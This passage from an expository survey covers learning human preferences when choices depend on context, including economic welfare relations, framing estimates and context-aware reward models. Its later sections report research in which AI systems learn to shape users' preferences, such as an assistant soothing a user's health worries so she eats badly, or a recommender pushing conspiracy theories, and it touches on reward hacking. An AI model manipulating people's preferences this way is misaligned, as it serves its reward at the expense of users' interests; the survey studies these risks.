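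Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because the explanations in the table are all about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanations in the table are not much more complex than the policy either, since a few lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of them. For the rational agent, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest reward.

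A realistic explanation, in which the person has sensible preferences and makes recognisable mistakes, is probably more complex. It has to specify the size of each mistake and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, because people's judgments about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and one could doubt it because the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might itself compute plans from preferences. In that case, the realistic explanation could be about as simple as the policy.

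Even then, simplicity would not distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Take any explanation that fits, and reverse the sign of both the reward function and the planner's response to it. In the new explanation the person wants the reverse of everything, and the program is only slightly longer or shorter. (Small differences can matter, since the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. But a program that looks for the highest reward is no longer than one that looks for the lowest, so nothing guarantees that the difference favours the truth.)

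Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and Alice reasons sensibly in both cases. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if they knew what each step represented.

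A learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### What modest assumptions can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions will be enough. Shah and colleagues tried some, starting with the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't help by itself, because the anti-rational agent also plans the same way every time. So they also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the learner already knows what people want in some of the tasks.

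The researchers tested these ideas on simulated agents that moved around a small grid looking for rewards. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning how the agents planned could give better estimates of their rewards than assuming the wrong kind of error. But learning this required replacing an exact planning method with a neural network, which lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. Better networks might reduce that loss.

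Other researchers have relied on stronger assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its explanations of simulated behaviour were similar to those of human judges, as one would expect if the program's designers and the judges shared the same normative assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which a learner can recover exact preferences from imperfect decisions, but the preference in that setting is only a trade-off between different types of mistake, such as false alarms and missed warnings.

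None of these assumptions settles how to interpret the tired person's choices. If people plan the same way when rested and tired, their choices must change because what they want changes. But whether tiredness affects planning is the question we are trying to answer. Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out the anti-rational agent and favours the explanation in which both choices are right, since that explanation involves no mistakes. But this reasoning, like Broome's approach of writing the setting into each option's description, can explain away any reversal, even one caused only by wording. To avoid this, the learner must already assume which contexts can change what people want.

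If we already know what people want in some tasks, their choices there can at least reveal carelessness. If tired people choose $5 over $6 more often than rested people do, tiredness makes them careless. But that doesn't show that tired people misjudge how much they would enjoy a run, and Shah and colleagues themselves expect people to have different biases in different tasks.

A modest assumption is more useful in the Amsterdam snack experiment. Suppose that how good a snack will be next week depends on how hungry the person is then, not on how hungry they were when choosing. The effect of hunger at the time of choosing must then involve a mistake, but the assumption doesn't show which choosers made it. One could also assume that people choose best for a state when they are in it, so that hungry people are the best judges of what to eat when hungry. Anyone who thinks hungry people merely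 give in to temptation would reject that second assumption.

### Comparisons that no context reverses

A more cautious learner could avoid the question of who is mistaken and keep only the preferences on which all contexts agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed this idea for economists who want to judge policies by people's choices without guessing at the motives behind them. They pair each set of available options X with an ancillary condition d, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator treats as irrelevant. C(X, d) contains the options that the person is willing to choose from X under condition d. The welfare-relevant domain is the collection of situations that count as evidence. The unambiguous choice relation P* is then

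x P* y if, for every (X, d) in the domain with both x and y in X, y is not in C(X, d)

In words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

If we treat all three contexts of the free evening as ancillary conditions, the only comparison we get is "C over F", as with Salant and Rubinstein's similar relation. Excluding contexts can add comparisons but cannot remove any. If we exclude the answers given when tired, the run beats the film in both remaining contexts, which adds "R over F". If we instead exclude the question about tomorrow, we add "C over R".

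The definition also uses choices from more than two options. Suppose someone picks a call over a run, a run over a film and a film over a call, which forms a cycle, but picks the call when all three are available. Since the person chose the call when the film was available, the film doesn't rank above the call, and the cycle disappears. The relation can never contain a cycle, because the person would then be unable to choose any option when offered all the options in the cycle. A learner that has only pairwise choices doesn't have this guarantee.

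Bernheim and Rangel proved that if a person picks an option from some set in a context that counts, the relation ranks no other option in that set above it. Any other relation with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

Only some changes of context are ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the condition would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option, while the moment of choosing is an ancillary condition. They treat hunger as part of the options, so that an option can specify what a person eats when hungry and what they eat when full. Tonight's tiredness seems to be part of the options too. But when someone chooses a snack for next week, their present hunger is not, because it affects only the choice.

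Few comparisons may survive, because each new context can remove them but never restore them. In the free evening example, three contexts have already removed two of the three comparisons. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if every conceivable situation counted, inconsistencies might make choices almost useless as a guide. But they reply that choices usually have a good deal of underlying coherence, which theories of inconsistent behaviour try to describe.

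The earlier example of weights on enjoyment and lasting benefit illustrates this reply. The film always comes last, and the call beats the run as long as the weight on lasting benefit is below 1/8. If that weight varies only between 0 and 0.1 across questions, all three comparisons hold. If it varies between 0 and 0.5, the film still comes last, but the call no longer always beats the run. Bernheim and Rangel proved a similar general result: as a person's choices approach those of someone with an ordinary utility function, the relation approaches the ordering that the function represents.

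That is reassuring only where the inconsistencies are small. The definition is also too strict for noisy answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose utility for the call is 2 higher than for the film still picks the film 12% of the time, and one such answer would delete the comparison. A practical version would have to estimate how often the person picks each option in each context, and keep a comparison only if the person chooses the same option most of the time in every context.

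Cailloux and Destercke describe methods with a similar rule, in which one option is necessarily preferred to another if every model that fits the person's answers ranks it higher. Suppose someone prefers scores of (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to scores of (0, 4, 0). If equal scores on a criterion make no difference, the person must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). These methods leave gaps where answers are missing, so more answers fill them, whereas more contexts create more gaps in the unambiguous choice relation.

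Bernheim and Rangel would also exclude contexts in which the person misunderstood the options, but identifying those takes evidence from outside the choices. Asking people which of their choices to trust doesn't provide that evidence. Suppose someone plans a run for tomorrow but chooses to watch a film when the time comes. If we ask beforehand which choice should count, the answer will also be a choice made in advance, so it can't show whether choices made in advance are the better guide. Asking whether to trust that answer would only raise the same problem again.

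### People whose choices don't depend on the frame

A learner has to observe someone in more than one context to find out whether they choose consistently, but many datasets contain only one answer per person. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) showed how to estimate what the consistent people in a group prefer without knowing which people are consistent.

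Suppose that 80% of people choose an option when the frame favours it, perhaps because it is the default, and 50% choose it when the frame favours the alternative. If frames only ever push people towards the option they favour, the 50% who chose the option against the frame would also have chosen it with the frame. Likewise, the 20% who rejected it when the frame favoured it would have rejected it anyway. So 70% of people are consistent, and 50/70 of them, or 71%, prefer the option. If Y(1) is the share who choose the option when the frame favours it and Y(0) the share who choose it otherwise, the general formula is

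share of consistent people who prefer the option = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what people want. If someone chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame.
- The people who see one frame are like the people who see the other, as they will be on average if the researcher assigns frames at random.
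- People who would choose the same option under both frames really prefer it. This fails if another bias affects them under both, as when someone turns down a pension plan in any form because they give too little weight to the future.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the frame encourages.

If some people do defy the frame, they pull the formula's estimate towards 50%, so the true figure is 71% or higher. Suppose 10% of people always choose against the frame. They make up 10 percentage points of the 50% who chose the option when the frame was against it, and 10 of the 20% who rejected it when the frame favoured it. That leaves 40% of the population who consistently prefer the option and 10% who consistently reject it, so 80% of consistent people prefer it. People without opinions cause a different problem, because someone who tosses a coin each time will give the same answer under both frames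 half the time without preferring either option.

The method suits effects such as the order of two chatbot replies, which researchers can randomise. If the two orders were equally common in the example, the option would win 65% of the choices in a standard learner's data, rather than the 71% the formula gives. The learner would still identify the right winner, because when the orders are equally common, an option wins more than half of all choices exactly when, by the formula, more than half of the consistent people prefer it. If one order were much more common, the wrong reply could win. The method suits moods less well, because tiredness and hunger can change what people want, as the seasons do.

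The estimate also leaves out the 30% of people who follow the frame. Since their choices don't show what they prefer, the share of the whole population that prefers the option could be from 50%, if none of them do, to 80%, if all of them do. If some people may defy the frame, the range widens to between 30% and 100%. Most people could then prefer the alternative even though at least half chose the option under each frame.

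To narrow the range, researchers have to know how people's preferences relate to their susceptibility to the frame. If the two are unrelated, the figure for everyone is 71%. But they may well be related, for instance if people who prefer the option have more at stake and so try harder to resist a default. A weaker assumption is that the two are unrelated among people of the same age, income and so on. Under that assumption, researchers can estimate the preferences of each group and weight the groups by size.

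Another approach is to make people less susceptible to the frame without changing what they want, perhaps by giving them more time. Suppose extra time changes the shares choosing the option under the two frames from 80% and 50% to 74% and 54%. Consistent people then make up 80% of the population instead of 70%, and those who prefer the option make up 54% instead of 50%. So only 4 in 10 of the newly consistent people prefer it, and the 71% found among the originally consistent people would have been a poor guess for them. The preferences of the 20% who still follow the frame remain unknown.

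Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% took part. Afterwards, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. Any estimate of what the other employees preferred depends on what one assumes about them.

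| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within each such group, they followed the default because they had less at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

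The majority for enrolment among consistent employees tended to be larger in groups that had more of them, which is evidence against assuming that everyone has the same preferences. Every row uses the same choices, so the fall from 77.7% to 56.1% comes entirely from the different assumptions.

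## By what standard could one context be trusted over another?

Someone who wants soup when cold and salad when hot is consistent if, following Broome, we treat "soup when cold" and "soup when hot" as different options. But we can explain away any reversal this way, even one caused only by wording. Invariance is therefore meaningful only if we can say which differences in context make an option different.

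### When are two options the same?

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. But Maurice explains that staying at home after turning down the mountains would make him feel like a coward. If that matters to him, "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are different options. He then ranks the options without a cycle, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

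If people could explain away every cycle of preferences by redescribing the options, transitivity would rule nothing out, so Broome suggests two remedies. We could count two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could split options as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between versions whose differences give no reason for a preference. Both remedies depend on a judgment about which preferences are rational, which consistency alone can't supply. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticises attempts to save rules like transitivity by redescribing the options.

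Broome's first remedy gives sensible answers for some cases in the free evening example. A tired run and a fresh one count as two options, because the tired one hurts more. Listing the activities in a different order gives no reason to count the run as a different option. But asking what the person will be glad of tomorrow doesn't change the run either, so Broome's rule doesn't settle which of the two answers an assistant should follow.

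The philosopher James Dreier proposed a less demanding test, asking what Maurice himself cares about. If he would rank "home instead of Rome" above mountaineering, a choice he could never face, his redescription is sincere. Mamou objects that a different person could make the same three choices because Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home. She would fail the test, though her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. A learner that used such a test would also have to trust answers to strange questions, such as whether someone would still choose the film if they were exhausted but running felt no harder.

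### Calm and informed answers

The philosopher John Rawls gave special weight to considered judgments, which exclude those we make when upset or frightened. He was writing about justice, but an assistant could apply the same filter when learning other preferences. The filter would plausibly discard the prices people put on a water bottle just after a sad film. If it also discarded answers given when tired, the assistant would send an exhausted person out for a run because they prefer running when rested.

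Excluding judgments made in untrustworthy moods goes wrong when a mood that generally impairs judgment is relevant to the thing being judged. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of someone alone outside at night who starts to find familiar routes threatening. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but when deprived of salt they come to want and like them. Sotala treats such shifts as appropriate responses to circumstances. A frightened person may judge a criminal trial poorly but still be good at judging which street to avoid, so a list of untrustworthy moods can't replace asking how the mood relates to the choice.

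Another standard is what a person would want if they were fully informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers this a partial solution, and mentions extending it to what people would come to want if they thought harder. Suppose the tired person expects the run to take 4 units of effort, making it worth 5 − 4 = 1, against 4 for the film. If running actually becomes easy after ten minutes and takes only 0.5 units, the run is worth 4.5, and a tired person who knew this would choose it. If the run really does take 4 units, more information changes neither the tired answer nor the rested one.

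This standard separates mistaken reversals from genuine ones, at least when someone can find out the facts, but it doesn't help when people change what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that informed preferences can drift, that people can deliberately take up a new way of life, and that preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones. And no fact about running determines how much tomorrow's satisfaction should count against tonight's comfort.

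Olivier Cailloux and Yves Meinard propose relying on judgments that survive counter-arguments. We could remind the tired person that they always feel better after a run, or the rested person that they slept badly last week. If the tired person still wants the film, we have more reason to believe them. But tiredness may affect which arguments persuade them, or whether they bother to listen, so we would also have to choose a context in which to present the arguments.

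Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, describes a dispute over the same difficulty between the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden. Sunstein holds that attempts to steer people's choices should make them better off by their own judgment. In his example, a man called Thomas wants an operation when he focuses on the benefits and doesn't want it when he focuses on the risks. Sugden replies that Thomas's judgment of what would make him better off also depends on the context, so we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in. Sunstein accepts that his criterion may not pick out one answer, but says it still limits how people may influence the choice. In the free evening, for example, it would forbid steering the person from the call to the film, since the person doesn't prefer the film to the call in any context so far.

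### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Sotala cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. A simple ranking of "take the drug" above "don't" omits this conflict. Sotala also describes an experiment in which children point to one of two trays of treats, knowing they will get the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so get the tray with two. They understand the rule, and they would presumably object to a learner that concluded they prefer fewer treats.

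If the person with the free evening wishes they were someone who runs even when tired, this standard favours the run. That wish could come from long reflection, or from colleagues who think resting is lazy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that social norms can shape preferences against a person's interests. The wish might also fade by ten in the evening. A preference about preferences can help settle a conflict, but it needs the same scrutiny as any other answer.

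Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann how little choices alone reveal about preferences, has proposed combining all of these preferences instead of picking one level to trust. He starts with partial preferences, each of which compares two situations that differ in only one respect. He gives each partial preference a weight, uses preferences about preferences to raise or lower the weights, and takes the weighted sum as a utility function.

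For someone fully tired, the run beats the film by 1 on enjoyment and by 10 on lasting benefit, and loses by 4 on effort. With weights of 1 on enjoyment and effort and 0.2 on lasting benefit, the run's total lead is 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, so the film wins. If a wish to care more about tomorrow doubles the weight on lasting benefit to 0.4, the lead is 1 − 4 + 4 = 1 and the run wins. The method gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how much the designers let that wish change the weight.

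A learner would also have to find the partial preferences. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a post on this approach, suggests estimating how a person would react to brief questions or other prompts within a short period such as a week. Each prompt would be the first of the period, so that earlier ones could not have changed the person's mind. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, the author answered "a bit of both", and expected differences in phrasing and timing to make some answers contradict each other.

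The individuation puzzle came up again when another commenter on the post described someone who prefers an apple today and an orange tomorrow. The author regarded this as a conditional preference, which depends on the circumstances and so involves no contradiction. The commenter agreed that adding conditions, up to the entire history of the universe, removes many contradictions, but doubted that this was enough for AI alignment.

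People may also want to follow different tastes at different times, for variety or just because they feel like it. A learner that averaged the apple days and the orange days into a slight preference for apples, and then served apples every day, would frustrate this wish. Sometimes a steadier preference explains the variation. Another post, *consistencies as meta preferences*, considers someone who wants a certain amount of social contact in an average week. Such a person might choose the call after three quiet evenings and the film after three busy ones. But some whims have no such explanation, and a person may still value being able to follow them.

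### Is there a stable preference to find?

All of these standards assume that some of a person's answers are closer to the truth than others. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 against a common form of this assumption, in which everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, but psychological errors distort their choices. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* examines whether psychologists could isolate a part of human thinking that corresponds to rational deliberation and produces preferences that don't depend on context, and concludes that this is unlikely to succeed.

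The difficulty remains even if the tired person makes no errors. With a perfect memory of past runs, unlimited willpower and all the time they need to think, they would still have to decide how much tonight's comfort matters compared with tomorrow's satisfaction, and good reasoning doesn't guarantee that they would decide the same way every evening.

This is a strong objection to treating every reversal as an error, but some answers can still be errors. We can tell that someone misread a question or was wrong about how long a film lasts without assuming an inner rational agent. We can correct these mistakes and still accept that the remaining answers may not form a single ordering.

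Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a different account of where orderings come from. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by separate values, weighs those values against each other as far as the context allows, and then acts. The second stage may fail. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either. This would explain how someone could have stable values but no overall ordering for a learner to find.

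The same researchers accept that an ordinary reward function can work in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They object to extending it to a person's whole life.

### Following norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, rather than try to satisfy a person's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. They think chatbot developers already do something like this. A rater who compares two replies for helpfulness is judging how well each meets a standard, and may not personally want either. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. It would be cautious about carrying a preference from one context to another, and it would respect values that can take priority over an immediate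 request. When the options are hard to compare, it would help the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best.

Such an assistant could suggest the film, mention that the person is usually glad the next day when they've gone for a run, and leave the choice to them, without having to decide whether the rested or the tired answer is the real one. I expect most people would find that more helpful than an assistant with a firm theory of their true preferences.

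The approach only partly avoids the problem of context. Raters have to interpret norms too, and may disagree about what "helpful" means, as with the replies about a landlord. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences to help them. And some assistants must act when they can't ask. If tickets go on sale while the person is asleep, the assistant has to buy them or not, and it can't tell from good manners which the person would want.

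### When the system changes the preference

A system that learns a person's preferences can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. She approves of what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

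In the researchers' formal model, a person's state of mind θ determines their reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state he rates this at −100, and once he believes in conspiracies he rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the results depend on whose ratings count:

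| Ratings the system maximises | Bob starts in his natural state | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's ratings at each moment | Shows him conspiracies | Shows him conspiracies |
| Bob's ratings at the start | Leaves him alone | Shows him conspiracies |

The first row assumes more than two steps. Over three steps, Bob's ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which gives the system an incentive to proceed despite his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble this row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The second row removes this incentive but can lock in whatever the person wanted when the system learned their preferences. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences during a bad period might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise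 have come to question.

Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, although in this one it may seem obvious that only the natural Bob's ratings should count. For instance, a teenager might hate practising the piano but later be grateful for having learned. The mathematics alone isn't enough to distinguish education from manipulation, just as choices alone weren't enough to distinguish preferences from errors.

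Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical. If a system may act only when every possible version of a person would find the result at least as good as inaction, it will often do nothing. The unambiguous choice relation has a similar weakness, since it loses comparisons as contexts are added. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change even though they have no complete theory of how to do it.

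A system that takes the context into account can have a related incentive to change that context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if it is rewarded for following whatever instructions are in force, it may do best by persuading the user to give easier ones. An assistant that plans someone's free evenings might keep them up late, since tired people are content with films and films are easy to arrange. The researchers suggest building systems that have no preference between one sequence of contexts and another, but say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

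### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that the aim should be to govern this influence. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. A system would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. The last column applies these constraints to Alice's assistant.

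| Constraint | What it requires | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | May pass, since she no longer feels torn |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves of what happened, judged by their preferences at the end | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy | Depends on the baseline and the limit |
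| Epistemic integrity | The person's factual errors don't grow | Fails if it misled her about her health |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps the person's options open when unsure what they want | Fails if poor health closes off options |

Reflective endorsement can't protect Alice by itself, because it relies on preferences that the assistant helped to create. If the assistant told her nothing false and only made her care less about her health, much of her protection has to come from bounded influence.

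Kanwal and Tran define the influence at time t as the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. They limit both the sum of these distances over time and the distance at each step. They intend the second limit to control how fast preferences change, but as written it controls how far they can move from the baseline. It would allow a sudden change that stayed within the limit and reject a very slow one that eventually went past it. The definition also compares only averages, so if a system were equally likely to make someone care much more or much less about lasting benefit, the average could match the baseline and the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the whole spread of possible preferences would fix this second problem.

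Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might sometimes be minimal intervention, or a human tutor for an educational system. They concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because protecting those preferences could protect the harm. They present the five constraints as one possible set, and leave open what the limits should be and how to measure them. They argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an assistant that suggests a film tonight would need fewer safeguards than one that plans someone's evenings for ten years.

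## How could a learner build a representation that holds across contexts?

After designers decide which changes of context should not affect an assistant's model of a person, they have to build a learner that behaves that way. Researchers have tried five approaches: keeping a person's weights fixed while letting context change the features, describing the context to the learner, training it to ignore specified nuisance factors, inferring people's errors together with their utilities, and changing the questions so that the answers suit the learner.

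### Fixed weights and changing features

The kitchen robot that may pass over a cold stove but not a hot one learns in two stages. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues start from base features φ, numbers between 0 and 1 that each describe one aspect of a state s, such as the robot's distance from the stove. In the first stage, the robot learns a calibrated version of each feature, φ′, which can also depend on the rest of the state, including the stove's heat. In the second stage, it learns a weight θ for each calibrated feature. With three features, the reward is

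R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + θ₃φ′₃(s)

In the first stage, the robot shows its owner two states and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, whatever the owner thinks of the states overall. If the feature is distance from a laptop, the owner might pick a state with an empty mug over one where a full mug is dangerously close. If the stove is off in both states, the owner can say that the robot respects stove distance equally well in each, however near it is to the stove. The robot fits each calibrated feature to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, using φ′ in place of utility. In the second stage, it asks which of two states the owner prefers.

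Suppose heat h and distance d both run from 0 to 1, and the calibrated stove feature is 1 − h(1 − d). The feature equals 1 at every distance when the stove is off, and equals d when the stove is at full heat. The owner gives this feature a weight of 3 and the route's shortness a weight of 1. One route passes over the stove (distance 0.1, shortness 1) and another goes around it (distance 0.9, shortness 0.2).

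| Stove | Route over the stove | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 | 3 × 1 + 0.2 = 3.2 |
| On full | 3 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.3 | 3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9 |

The better route changes while the weights stay at 3 and 1, but the researchers assumed the weights were stable without testing this. A feature affects the reward only through its product with its weight, so doubling the differences in a feature has the same effect as doubling its weight. The design attributes every effect of context to the features, which works for tiredness in the free evening example but less well for the question about tomorrow. We could let the question rescale enjoyment and lasting benefit, but then calling the weights fixed would mean very little.

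Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the design on a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, against learners that trained one shared representation on up to 50 different sets of preferences. Once it had learned the features, the robot needed about a tenth as many comparisons to learn a new preference equally well. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. The tenfold reduction leaves out the first stage, which took 100 questions when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The other learners had just as many practice questions, so the test is fair, but an owner would benefit only if the robot reused the features for several tasks. The simulated owners also followed the same two-part formula as the robot, which real owners may not.

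Twelve people then taught a robot how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person and how far to stay from a stove, answering 100 questions about each. Without knowing which was which, they rated the original feature and versions trained on 25, 50 or all 100 answers. They rated every trained version above the original, and the ratings levelled off after 50 questions. Their preferences about the utensil's distance from a person varied, with six people sharing one general pattern and the other six having five different ones. The study shows that people can answer these questions, but it did not test whether their weights stay the same from one context to another.

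In the simulations, the feature learned for the stove example still wrongly varied with distance when the stove was off, because randomly chosen pairs of states can miss important parts of the range. The method also needs a list of features that people can understand, which is easier to write for a robot arm than for a chatbot.

### Describing the context to the learner

A language model can read a description of the context along with the replies it is judging. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the problem into working out the context and predicting the preference within it. For a prompt x and possible contexts z, let Δ be the true difference in utility between two replies, averaged over contexts, and Δ_z the difference in context z. With hats for the learner's estimates,

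|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z|x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|

The first sum is the error in predicting preferences within each context, and the second is the error in guessing how likely each context is. In the free evening example, the run leads the film by 1 when the person is rested and trails it by 3 when they are tired. If they are tired half the time, the run trails by 1 on average. A learner that knows both differences exactly but thinks the person is tired only 20% of the time will put the run ahead by 0.2. This error of 1.2 comes entirely from misjudging how often the person is tired.

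A more detailed context makes the preference easier to predict, but the context itself is harder to guess. At one extreme, the context could be "the preferred reply is the second one", which leaves no preference to predict. The approach therefore assumes that some moderately detailed description determines the preferred reply in many comparisons.

To test whether models use the context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. The right choice depends on which of these the student was asked to address, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance. An existing reward model chose correctly 87% of the time when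 the context was a short criterion and 75% when it was a description of the situation. After further training on such examples, it scored 98% and 96% on new prompts. It also improved from 68% to 79% on a dataset made by another group, so it had not merely memorised the contexts in its training examples.

The trained model could also use a description of a person instead of a criterion. GPT-4 Turbo judged the test examples as five imaginary users would, then tried to describe each user from a sample of these judgments. The reward model agreed with the users 53% of the time without a description, 76% with one based on 32 judgments and 80% with the true description. But a language model produced both the judgments and the descriptions, and real people are probably less consistent.

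Models can also fail to adjust fully to the context they are given. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to prefer bad replies, which should have reversed most judgments. On votes from the website Chatbot Arena, their trained model matched people's choices 77% of the time without the instruction. A full reversal would have lowered that to about 23%, but it fell only to 52%. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a similar weakness in two language models used as judges. When the stated criterion conflicted with the model's preference when given no criterion, accuracy fell by 26% for GPT-4o-mini and by 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

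The problem also appears in recent research. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a person's past comparisons as context, then swapped the labels so that every reply the person had chosen appeared as rejected. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite tastes, yet 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did make some use of the history, since including it raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97% on one dataset. They may have relied on clues such as which questions the person had asked, and relied little on which replies the person had chosen.

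The researchers' remedy is to have each past comparison change some of the model's internal weights W directly:

W ← W + η v (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ

Here k₊ and k₋ are the model's summaries of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the step size. Swapping the labels now reverses the change to the weights. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

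PrefPalette, the model of Reddit votes, uses the forum as context. Its weights on the 19 attributes depend on the post and the comment and add up to 1. Li and colleagues found that it picked the more popular comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o, which had no training on the forums. The best earlier model with such training scored 83.7%, so the attributes added only 1.2 percentage points. PrefPalette learned from comments from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. Something about the context had evidently changed even though the forum names were the same.

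### Training the learner to ignore nuisances

If designers can name something that shouldn't matter, such as a reply's length, they can train the learner to disregard it. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if a reply would get the same score at any length, with everything else about it unchanged. Testing this directly would require the same reply at several lengths, which is hard to arrange. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, a different team, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), therefore sort replies into groups by length and penalise the model if its scores differ between groups. The model minimises

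−average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ Σ D(P_m, P_n)

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, P_m is the distribution of scores in length group m, and D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The sum covers every pair of groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

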